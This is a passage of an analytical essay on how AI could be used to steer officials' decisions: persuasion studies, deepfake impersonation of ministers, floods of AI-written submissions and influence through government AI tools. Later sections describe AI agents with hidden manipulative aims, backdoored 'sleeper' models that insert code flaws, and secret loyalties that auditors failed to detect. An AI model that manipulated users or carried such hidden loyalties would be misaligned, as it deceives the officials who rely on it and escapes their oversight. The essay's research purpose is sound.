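Neither measure can replace the other, because counting manipulative phrases does not show whether anyone will fall for them, and a change of mind may result from a fair argument. Both matter for the thresholds that developers set for dangerous models. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), DeepMind's summary of the work, Helen King cautions that behaviour in a controlled lab setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

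A smaller experiment came closer to reflexive control because it gave the AI a particular choice to promote. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to consider hypothetical problems, such as which product to buy or how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The first agent tried to help, the second had a hidden aim, and the third had the same kind of hidden aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

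In the financial problems, about 60% of choices moved to a harmful option after a conversation with either manipulative agent. With the helpful agent, the figure was 28% in the paper's results section and 36% in its abstract. In the emotional problems, the figures were about 42% for the manipulative agents and 13% for the helpful one.

The list of tactics hardly changed how often people switched to a harmful option, but it may have made them more suspicious. In the financial problems, 29% of people who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the agent with only a hidden aim and none for the helpful agent. A controller who wants to stay hidden might therefore do better without the tactics.

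The headline figures from Sabour and colleagues count any switch to a harmful option, even if the agent was promoting a different one. But participants did rate the promoted options more highly afterwards. The products and conflicts were imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose.

### Would officials respond in the same way?

None of these experiments tested people who were making decisions for a government. The participants had volunteered for online studies, and the most they could lose was a small bonus. Officials have advisers and know their subject. They have often defended a position in public, so changing their minds can be embarrassing. They also often hear one-sided arguments from lobbyists, which ought to make them warier of new ones.

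The experiments provide limited evidence of how much this helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, although even the more knowledgeable people were unlikely to be experts. In the basic-income study, the open conversation may have had less effect on people with stronger views, but this depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

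The closest thing to a test on officials is a study of cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite stronger evidence against it.

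This is mildly reassuring, but the cadets were students who took part for a little course credit, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training made the difference. They also tested how people use advice, not how they respond to an argument designed to produce a particular mistake. A cadet who is good at spotting an unreliable algorithm might still be persuaded by 37 well-chosen facts.

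How far the results apply to officials probably depends more on the decision than on the official's rank. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people had firm views on it. A president deciding whether to go to war has firm views, a large staff and plenty of rival advice. A deputy minister deciding on an obscure technical standard may, like the people in the experiments, have none of these.

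Staff do not always protect an official from AI persuasion. An aide who drafts a minister's briefing may be younger, less expert and less committed to a position than the minister, and so easier to persuade. If an AI convinces the aide, the minister reads its argument in a trusted colleague's words, with no sign that an AI was involved.

A better experiment would have working civil servants and their usual colleagues work from a realistic file, with a few days to choose between several options. Some would receive AI-written arguments for one option, and researchers would record which option each civil servant recommended. Until someone does this, the results from the public are evidence of what AI can do once it has a person's attention, but a poor guide to how often it would change a government's decision.

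### Impersonating someone the official trusts

Few officials will spend 14 minutes exchanging messages with a stranger about policy, but they will talk to a foreign minister they have already met. AI can now imitate a familiar person's face and voice during a live call.

In September 2024 someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba emailed the office of Ben Cardin, the chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, to ask for a video meeting. Kuleba had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister and had met Cardin before. The Senate's security office found that the caller's live video and audio were consistent with "past encounters", according to a notice quoted in The Guardian's *US senator targeted by deepfake caller posing as Ukrainian diplomat* (2024). The Washington Post's *Senator Lured Into Deepfake Call With ‘Malign Actor’ Posing as Ukrainian* (2024) reports that lawmakers and aides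 thought the caller was probably using a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a person's face or voice.

The caller's questions seem to have exposed the impersonation. GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin's deepfake debacle* reports that the false Kuleba asked sensitive foreign policy questions, including whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department, where officials told him it was a deepfake. The imitation was good enough to get the caller into the meeting, but the real Kuleba would presumably not have asked those questions in that way.

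Nobody publicly identified the caller, so the purpose is uncertain. The Guardian describes the call as a suspected attempt at election interference. A recorded answer about missiles might have embarrassed Cardin or his party. If that was the aim, the caller was trying to induce only a small decision, to say something quotable. There is no evidence that the caller wanted him to vote a certain way or delay a bill.

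In the best-known case of 2025, according to a State Department cable, someone used AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress over the messaging app Signal. The department thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts. Officials said the attempts failed, but press reports at the time did not explain how the impostor was discovered.

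In 2026 most of the reported cases were about money. In October, Mexican authorities arrested the former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, along with several relatives and a bodyguard. Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) reports that they are suspected of using cloned voices to extort "substantial amounts of money" from judges, governors and employees of the presidency. If so, the scheme worked on senior officials for a time, but extortion is coercion rather than reflexive control.

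Criminals also pose as officials and candidates to deceive other people. Someone posing as Singapore's prime minister joined a Zoom call and helped defraud a victim of US$3.8 million (Beltran, 2026, *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*). Before the US midterm elections, the FBI warned of scammers who cloned candidates' voices to get money and voters' personal data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*).

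The largest of these frauds targeted Fideuram, an Italian private bank. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that a false WhatsApp identity and a cloned voice helped to trigger transfers of $108 million, and that the bank had still not recovered about €36 million. The criminals got the specific decision they wanted, but an employee who pays because the boss appears to have ordered it has done little reasoning. The fraud is therefore closer to Lefebvre's category of handing the opponent a finished decision than to supplying the grounds for one.

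A minister would be harder to deceive this way. A bank employee may be able to send money on a superior's instructions, but few people can instruct a minister, and other people usually handle a minister's important decisions before they take effect. An impostor would be more likely to succeed with a request that fits the person being impersonated and that the minister can grant alone, such as a private assurance or an early look at a document. Larger or stranger requests give the minister more reason to call the real person back.

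A recording may be safer for the impostor than a live call, where the target can become suspicious of the questions and hang up, as Cardin did. Khasbulatov and Rutskoi could only listen to the radio conversation staged in Moscow in 1993. That conversation needed two officers who were willing to perform, but anyone with samples of their voices could now produce something similar without them.

The known cases can't show how often impersonation succeeds, because they come to light when a target becomes suspicious or money goes missing. If an official changed a clause in a draft regulation after a call from an impersonator, there might be no suspicion and no missing money. Such cases may exist, but the lack of evidence for them is no reason to assume they are common.

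### Why a changed opinion is not enough

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions, but a controller needs the target to make a particular decision. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether changing people's opinions also changes what they do, using 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence of a correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A message that does well in an opinion survey may therefore be poor at getting someone to act.

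The average shift in opinion also doesn't show whose decisions changed. Suppose a minister will approve an export licence only if their support for it is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A 13-point increase changes the decision of a minister who starts at 40, but not of one who starts at 30 and still falls short, or one who starts at 60 and would have approved the licence anyway. The controller therefore needs to know where a particular minister starts, so profiling matters even when the argument is strong.

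Even an official who is fully persuaded may do something the controller did not want. Suppose a controller tries to get a regional governor to evacuate a town by convincing them that a nearby dam is unsafe. A convinced governor could evacuate the town, lower the water level or send engineers to inspect the dam. If the argument convinces the governor half the time and the three responses are equally likely, the controller gets the evacuation one time in six. A more persuasive argument can raise that to at most one in three. To do better, the controller has to know how this governor reacts to such warnings, or give them a reason to reject the other two responses.

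The controller can sometimes get the decision they want without changing the target's opinion. A committee chair who firmly supports an arms shipment might postpone the vote after a caller impersonating a colleague falsely reports that two members have switched sides. The chair still wants the shipment and is delaying the vote to save it. A survey of the chair's views on the shipment before and after the call would find no persuasion, although the caller got the delay they wanted.

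## Using AI to delay or rush a decision

It is usually easier for a controller to make an official do nothing than to make the official change sides, because the official only has to stay unsure until it is too late to act and does not have to believe anything false. AI helps cause this delay because it can easily produce material that takes people time to check. It can also rush a decision by convincing an official that there is no time to check anything.

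### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a report warns that saboteurs may attack a port. Closing the port costs 40, in whatever unit the official cares about, if the alarm is false. Ignoring the warning costs 100 if the threat is real. For simplicity, the right decision costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, ignoring it has an expected cost of 100*p* and closing the port has an expected cost of 40(1 − *p*). The official should therefore close the port when

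100*p* > 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 40/140, or about 0.286.

An official who thinks the threat is as likely as not (*p* = 0.5) should close the port. To prevent this, the controller only has to lower *p* to 0.286, which takes evidence 2.5 times as likely to appear if there is no threat as if there is one. The official would still believe there was a better than one-in-four chance of an attack. Convincing the official that the threat is almost certainly false (*p* = 0.05) would take evidence 19 times as likely to appear if there is no threat.

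The controller may be able to delay the decision without changing *p*. Suppose someone promises conclusive evidence tomorrow, and a day's delay costs 10 if the threat is real. Waiting then has an expected cost of 5, compared with 20 for closing the port now, so the official should wait. If the evidence does not arrive but someone promises it again, the same calculation favors waiting another day. After five days the port is still open, and the delay has had an expected cost of 25, more than closing the port on the first day would have cost.

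A sensible official would learn from the broken promises. Each day of waiting adds an expected loss of 5 for a chance to save 20, so waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence has more than a 25% chance of arriving the next day. Suppose the official is at first 90% sure that the promise is genuine and that, if it is, the evidence has a 50% chance of arriving each day. The official should then give up after four days without evidence. By then the delay has already caused an expected loss of 20, as much as closing the port at the start, and a believable new excuse could keep the official waiting longer.

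### Making evidence harder to trust

Ionov and Komov both recommended interfering with the enemy's time or attention, but in their day people had to write the conflicting reports. *The Last Undefended Perimeter*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes how this can be done on a larger scale with AI. In April 2026 researchers at Sensity AI, a firm that detects deepfakes, documented more than a thousand AI-generated Russian videos, with separate sets for Ukrainian soldiers, Ukrainian civilians and Western audiences. The article argues that the videos were meant to make the truth so hard to establish that most people stop trying, rather than to persuade anyone of a particular claim. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) likewise says that, for some adversaries, getting audiences to stop believing any source is an end in itself.

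Both articles are mainly about the public. A minister with an intelligence service does not depend on TikTok for information, and the videos alone can't establish what their makers intended. But the same approach could work on officials who receive conflicting reports. Two forged reports that support opposite conclusions might leave *p* at 0.5 while giving the official a good reason to wait until someone resolves the conflict.

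A fake can take up its target's time even if it fools no one. In March 2022, early in Russia's full-scale invasion, a crude deepfake showed President Zelensky calling on Ukrainians to surrender. People quickly exposed it, but the Ukrainian government still had to divert attention to refuting it, as Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*. Better tools have since made such videos much cheaper to produce, while careful checking is still slow.

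Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend". Suppose an official sees a genuine video of saboteurs near the port but has not yet authenticated it. If such a video would appear 80% of the time when the threat is real, and hoaxers would produce a similar one 4% of the time when it is not, seeing the video should raise *p* from 0.5 to about 0.95. Closing the port now would then have an expected loss of 1.9, compared with 9.5 for waiting a day to authenticate the video, so the official should close it. If fakes become so easy to make that the 4% rises to 40%, the same video raises *p* only to about 0.67, even if nobody has forged anything about this port. The expected loss is then 13.3 for closing now and 6.7 for waiting, so the official should wait.

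### Fabricated media in two wars

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought briefly in May 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor* reports that on 31 May General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, said countering false narratives had taken up 15% of the force's operational bandwidth. This is a rare estimate of how false stories affect decision-makers rather than the public, but it is one officer's figure and covers every kind of false story, not only those made with AI. Chauhan was also arguing for a dedicated information warfare branch, which gave him a reason not to understate the problem. StratNews Global reports that he said India had kept full operational clarity throughout, which would mean the false stories took up staff time without confusing the commanders.

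Some fakes reached people in authority through the press. RNZ (2025) reports that a deepfake meant to undermine Pakistani morale reached mainstream news debates before anyone debunked it. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) examined 437 misleading posts about the conflict on X. Of these, 179 came from verified accounts, and only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction written by users. In Tech Policy Press, the same researchers describe mainstream newsrooms as "amplifiers rather than filters".

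Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, fell for one of the fakes. On 15 May, he told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called the Pakistan Air Force the "undisputed king of the skies". The article had supposedly appeared on the front page on 10 May, but Geo News' *Fact-Check* found that it was not in that day's edition. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* says only that the page may have been made with AI. Dar embarrassed himself, but it is hard to name a decision that the fake changed, because the fighting had ended in a ceasefire and he was using the article to support what he already thought.

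Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video* (2026) reports that during the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, US President Donald Trump saw a video of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire, called his generals and asked, "What's with the Abraham Lincoln?" They told him it was fake. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026), he called this his "first glimpse of AI". He told the story in mid-March, but the call may have taken place earlier. PolitiFact cites a fact-check from 1 March that traced one such clip to an old video game, though Trump may have seen a different clip.

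The video led the president to make a phone call and apparently had no other effect. He could ask people who knew where the ship was and whether it was on fire. The Soufan Center describes a similar case from December 2025, in which an African leader believed an AI-generated video of a coup in France and sent it to President Emmanuel Macron, who could easily correct the mistake.

Trump also dismissed real evidence. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that he said the "kamikaze boats" Iran had shown did not exist, although Reuters had verified footage of them from the Iraqi port of Basra. In the footage, explosive-laden Iranian boats appeared to attack two fuel tankers, killing at least one crew member. Trump also called pictures of a rally of 250,000 people for Iran's new supreme leader "totally AI generated" and said it never took place. Republic World's *Trump Accuses Iran of Using AI to Spread Fake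 Wartime Propaganda* (2026) notes that several large pro-government rallies had taken place in Tehran, though no credible report gave that figure.

Trump's public statements may not reflect what he believed, and the US Navy presumably knew about the boats. But if he did doubt the footage, his doubt probably did not help Iran, which would have wanted its enemies to fear the boats. Iranian state media had also claimed a successful strike on the Abraham Lincoln, which made their true claims easier to dismiss. A controller who spreads fakes to create doubt may later need the target to believe something, and the lingering doubt will make that harder.

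People can also mistake genuine videos for fakes. When rumours spread in March 2026 that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, his office released a genuine video, but users claimed to see a sixth finger on one hand, according to Euronews (2026). He then released several more videos, but BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that each one met with more doubt. Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* reports that one detection tool rated a real video of him in a coffee shop as "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other tools reached the opposite conclusion. The doubters were mostly social media users. Their doubt would have mattered more if an ally had been waiting for his word before making a military decision.

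In a nuclear crisis, a leader who retaliates against an attack that never happened may start a nuclear war, so acting on a false alarm could do as much harm as ignoring a real attack. The threshold for acting would then rise from 0.286 in the port example to 0.5, and a forger who wanted retaliation would need stronger evidence. But a leader with minutes to decide can't wait a day for better evidence. None of the fakes from May 2025 is known to have influenced a decision about nuclear weapons.

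### Floods of submissions

Officials can also run out of time because they have too much to read. The law often requires public bodies to process what people send them. The effort of writing used to keep the volume down, though determined people could still overwhelm an office without advanced AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that after the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert substantial staff time from running elections.

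With AI, this takes far fewer people. The Scottish Information Commissioner, who hears appeals about requests for public records, received 120 appeals from two individuals in two months, and the evidence showed that AI had generated all of them. MFMac's *FOI and AI* (2026), an article by a law firm, adds that total appeals rose by 83% in a year. Even a small flood can cause long delays if an office has little spare capacity. If an office can decide 110 appeals a month and normally receives 100, an extra 120 over two months would leave it with a backlog of 100, which would take ten months to clear.

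*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest survey of the problem. It searched public services in 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI, and found 84 cases in 11 of the countries. Government officials named AI in 58 of these cases. The number of requests rose in 60% of the cases, and requests became longer or more complex in 90%. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

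Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to prove that AI caused the surges, some of which began before the release of ChatGPT. They describe the strain so far as moderate. Most of the people involved acted in good faith, and only a few cases were organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations. Someone who uses AI to appeal against a refused benefit wants to win the appeal, not to slow down the court, so most of these surges are not reflexive control even when they cause long delays.

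Deliberately flooding an agency with letters does not always count as reflexive control either. If the agency misses a deadline because its staff have too many letters to process, nobody has decided to be late, and the case belongs with the "destructive" methods that Lefebvre set apart. But if the agency's head reads the letters, concludes that the public needs more time and extends the consultation, that is a decision someone may have planned. High volume can also make staff less careful instead of slower, as in approval fatigue.

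Measurements of how much of the mail AI writes vary widely:

- **Consumer complaints.** About 18% of the text in US financial consumer complaints appeared to be AI-assisted by late 2024, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).
- **Lawsuits.** A study by MIT and the University of Southern California covered 4.5 million US federal civil cases. Suits by people without a lawyer have nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular, and one in five complaints contains AI-generated text, as The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports.
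- **Comments on regulation.** Of 144 comments in two proceedings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a detection tool classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. These figures come from the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that AI wrote from the institute's data.

Detection tools make mistakes, and the FCC sample is tiny. The comments also came mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which can pay professionals to write. AI use is probably more common among individuals who want money or a ruling and could not previously afford help. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data and information regulator, published *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) in response to officials who say that AI-generated freedom of information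 requests are becoming more numerous and more complex, and that some misquote the law.

The clearest case of a flood of comments aimed at a particular decision comes from California. In June 2025, the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles voted on a plan to charge fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails against this plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing individual letters. It rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails. According to agency insiders cited in *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times article, the emails "almost certainly influenced"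 the decision.

There is good evidence that the campaign was planned, because the consultant Matt Klink publicly took credit for it, and the emails did arrive. It is less clear that they changed the result, because almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the proposal, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board of a legal challenge. But two votes the other way would have reversed the outcome, so even a small effect could have been enough. AI's contribution is also unclear, since the company did not explain how it had used it.

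Large numbers of comments may impress an elected politician more than an agency's technical staff. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations from 2016 to 2026. About 25 million of them came from one FCC proceeding in 2017, many from mass campaigns that used templates, years before ChatGPT. Software can group near-identical letters so that staff read each version once. AI can word every letter differently, which makes grouping harder, but it has not yet made the letters as useful as human ones. When *DOCKET* tested language models by having them comment on proposed rules, only 18% to 30% of their feedback matched points that people had raised, and it was less specific and cited less evidence than human comments.

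Legislators' offices may be easy to keep busy with AI-written email. The Brennan Center describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators, half written by people and half by GPT-3, an early language model. On three issues, the response rates were statistically indistinguishable, and on the other three, legislators answered the AI's emails only about 2% less often. Each answer took up some of an office's time, and current models write far better than GPT-3.

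### False urgency

A controller can also use this calculation to rush a decision, by making delay seem more harmful. The official at the port will wait for tomorrow's evidence if a day's delay would cause a loss of 10 when the threat is real. If the controller convinces the official that this loss would be more than 40, the expected loss from waiting rises above 20, and closing the port now becomes the better choice. The official is no more certain that the threat is real, but now thinks there is no time to wait for the evidence.

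The target may already have a rule that calls for immediate action. On 3 December 2025 a tremor shook Lancashire in north-west England, and an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster began to circulate online. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped traffic on the line, which disrupted 32 passenger and freight trains, according to Misbar (2025).

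Stopping the trains was a sensible response to a picture that might have been real. If running a train onto a broken bridge is 1,000 times as bad as stopping the trains for no reason, the operator should stop them whenever the chance of damage exceeds about 0.1%. After a real tremor, a single picture is enough to raise the chance above that. In a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the transport minister Lord Hendy said that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, "such as a call from a member of the public". Its staff stop trains without waiting for confirmation, and meanwhile check the facts using drivers' reports, cameras and sensors on the structure.

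Hendy's comparison also suggests that AI added little, because a hoax phone call could have stopped the trains too. The case would be reflexive control only if whoever made the picture wanted to stop the trains. The stoppage did little lasting harm because trains can run again once someone has inspected the bridge. False urgency is more dangerous when nobody can undo the decision, as with a missile launch, or when checking takes longer than the supposed deadline allows.

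### Delay without AI, and checking with it

A missed deadline is weak evidence that a stalling operation worked, because the agency might well have missed it anyway. The California fees had been in preparation for nearly two years before the emails arrived, and many public services have little spare capacity even in normal times.

AI also helps the people who have to read and check submissions. At least seven US federal agencies report using it to analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule. Schmitz and colleagues found that in a quarter of the cases they collected, governments introduced AI tools in response to the surge. They expect governments to be able to stop most floods,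 though often through fees or other obstacles that also keep out honest applicants.

US agencies must give reasons for their rules, but they generally can't explain how an AI system reached its conclusions. A tool that sorts letters also affects whose arguments the staff see, and its mistakes may be hard to spot among thousands of letters.

People caught most of the recorded wartime fakes within hours or days, often by asking someone who knew the answer, but the record leaves out the fakes that nobody caught. Claims of a burning aircraft carrier or a coup in Paris are also unusually easy to check. A forged laboratory result in a permit application, or an invented witness in a complaint, might delay a decision by months while an official who can't simply ask someone who knows tries to find out whether it is real.

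## Influence through the AI tools that officials use

Colonel Leonenko thought in 1995 that computers could expose a trick but lacked a person's intuition. He wanted officers to act against reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems as well as people. Thomas quotes him as calling these systems "impassive in assessing what is occurring".

Thomas describes two layers that a controller might target. One is the sensors, satellites and radars that collect information, and the other is the people who make decisions from it. The Yugoslav decoys in Kosovo targeted the sensors. Whoever ordered strikes on the decoys may have reasoned well from the data they had.

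Such tricks still work on machines. In 2026 an interviewee told Air Force Times that automatic targeting in Ukraine catches less than half of the targets because of camouflage. According to Pentagon figures in the same article, Maven, the US military's main targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures were published in 2024, and Maven has probably improved since.

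Decision-support systems now also do some of the work of the second layer. A language model can read the reports, select what seems relevant and explain what it means. Part of the official's filter is then software, and if that software is a commercial product, the controller can buy a copy and study it.

### From source material to decision

Suppose an official must decide whether a foreign company may buy a port terminal, and an aide asks an AI tool for a brief with options. The tool searches for documents, summarises them and lists the options in some order. The tool's supplier can influence nearly all of these stages, and an outsider, such as the company or its government, can influence some of them.

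| Stage | What an outsider could influence | What the supplier could influence | What the official sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source material | Which articles, filings and studies exist | What the model learned from | Usually nothing |
| Retrieval | Which documents look relevant | How the tool ranks sources | A few citations |
| Summary | Wording that the software may repeat | Which points the model stresses | Two pages of fluent prose |
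| Ranked options | Very little, except through the earlier stages | Which options appear, and in what order | A short list with one option at the top |
| Human choice | The deadline, and what other advisers say | How confident the tool sounds | A decision that feels like their own |

The tool leaves out information at each stage. It might find 200 relevant documents, use ten of them and condense those into three options. An official who checks every citation still learns nothing about the other 190 documents.

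Or Cohen-Sasson, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, proposes a test for when influencing an AI tool counts as manipulation. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Cohen-Sasson on Machine Manipulation* (2026), the test is whether an input is evidence relevant to the decision or is aimed at the machine's mechanism. The port company would be offering evidence if it published its safety record, but aiming at the mechanism if it added text that people would overlook but the software would read.

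This test would catch crude tricks, but it can miss reflexive control. The company might choose the decision it wants and then publish ten accurate studies, expecting the tool to find them and the official to draw the obvious conclusion. This would pass the test because the company supplied only evidence.

Some military writers see this kind of influence as an opportunity. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) describes using AI to filter information and sequence options "in ways that constrain adversary response sets". This comes close to reflexive control, though Annett doesn't use the term and gives no example of the method working.

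A few systems act without a final human decision. White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, calls these "predict-act" systems. A commander sets a confidence threshold in advance, and the machine acts by itself once a prediction crosses it, as some air-defence systems already do. White warns that an enemy could feed false signals to the sensors and trigger an action the enemy had predicted. Nobody would be reasoning about the decision at that point, so this is closer to triggering an automatic mechanism than to reflexive control. But the commander does reason when choosing the threshold, so an enemy who influenced that choice would be using reflexive control in the full sense.

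### How much officials use these tools

Both houses of the US Congress allow members and staff to use chatbots for official work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* reports that the House bought 6,000 Microsoft Copilot licences in 2025 and that about half are in use. Staff use chatbots to write speeches, sort letters from constituents and draft amendments. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions.

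House rules forbid staff to let AI finalise legislation, but most of the staff whom reporters interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. In the summer of 2026, one office submitted a summary of a defence amendment with a time stamp and the words "Claude responded" still in it, apparently because nobody had read the first line carefully. Copilot refuses to criticise politicians or parties. This is a harmless form of supplier influence, because the user can see the refusal.

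The executive branch has gone at least as far in adopting AI tools. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes that the government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025. The Pentagon also signed agreements with four leading AI companies that year, each worth up to $200 million.

Armed forces use more specialised systems. Kahn and colleagues list Delta, GisArta and Kropyva in Ukraine, and Gospel and Lavender in Israel. They also cite a US Army corps that used Maven to match, with 20 people, the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven covered most of the stages in the table. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, drone images and intercepted communications into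 one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action, including which munitions to use.

These accounts establish that officials use the tools a great deal. They don't reveal how often a decision would have been different without them.

### Propaganda in chatbot answers

A state can try to influence these tools from outside by publishing large amounts of material for chatbots to pick up. Two tests from 2025 produced very different results on how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories spread by Pravda, a Russian network of websites, and found that they repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, found false claims in 5% of the answers collected from four chatbots and references to the network's sites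 in 8%.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard included leading questions and requests to write up the false story, which few officials would make. Alyukov and colleagues found that the references to Pravda appeared mostly on narrow subjects with little reliable coverage, so they attributed them more to a shortage of good sources than to any Russian skill.

That explanation is less reassuring for officials than for the public. Most people ask chatbots about widely reported subjects, but a desk officer may ask about a minor party in a small country or a dispute over one mine, where a handful of planted articles could be most of what there is to find. However, both tests used public chatbots that newer models have since replaced, and neither measured anyone's decisions. Getting a chatbot to repeat a false story also falls far short of getting an official to make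 a particular choice.

### Hidden loyalties

A supplier can train the model to favour a particular side, without having to plant articles. The Foundation for American Innovation, drawing on a report by IAPS, distinguishes three versions of the problem. A model may have a general ideological bias, a backdoor that makes it do something covert when a specific condition appears, or a secret loyalty that makes it advance one actor's interests whenever it can.

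Only the backdoor easily fits the narrow definition of reflexive control, since someone could design it to influence one decision, for example by changing how the model summarises the bids for a certain contract. General bias pushes many decisions in the same direction, but nobody has chosen which ones. The person who trains a secret loyalty into a model may have no particular decision in mind, but the model could work out which decision would help its patron and select the evidence accordingly, which would make the model itself the controller.

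Experiments have shown that AI models can have hidden behaviour. In 2024 researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data found the goal, but the team that could only ask the model questions, which is all that most outside auditors can do, did not.

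The Foundation for American Innovation worries most about the US executive branch, which buys the models, regulates their makers and employs the only officials who can test them. An administration would have good reason to check models for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but little reason to check them for loyalty to itself. A company might also guess what the administration would like without anyone asking for it.

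This is an argument about incentives, and the commentary gives no example of a government model with a secret loyalty. Such a scheme would also be risky for a company, because many employees work on a model and any of them could expose the scheme. Still, the failed audit makes the lack of known cases weaker evidence against such schemes than it would be if outsiders could reliably find them.

### Do people follow bad advice?

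Influence over a tool is useful to a controller only if people act on the tool's output. Automation bias has contributed to accidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines cases from Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US air defences, and concludes that the bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

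*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on security decisions. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to say whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, which they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

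People with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed. They had a 25% chance of changing their answer after the algorithm's advice, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. These figures include switches to the right answer as well as to the wrong one, so they measure influence rather than error. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make some officials easier to mislead, though the differences are small and the study did not test any training.

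Kahn and colleagues' West Point study gave cadets the same task and compared them with young, university-educated people from this survey. They looked at the easier pictures, where a careful person could see the right answer, and at cases where the algorithm contradicted the participant's first choice. Cadets gave in to wrong advice in 3.9% of these disagreements, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Among only the disagreements where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

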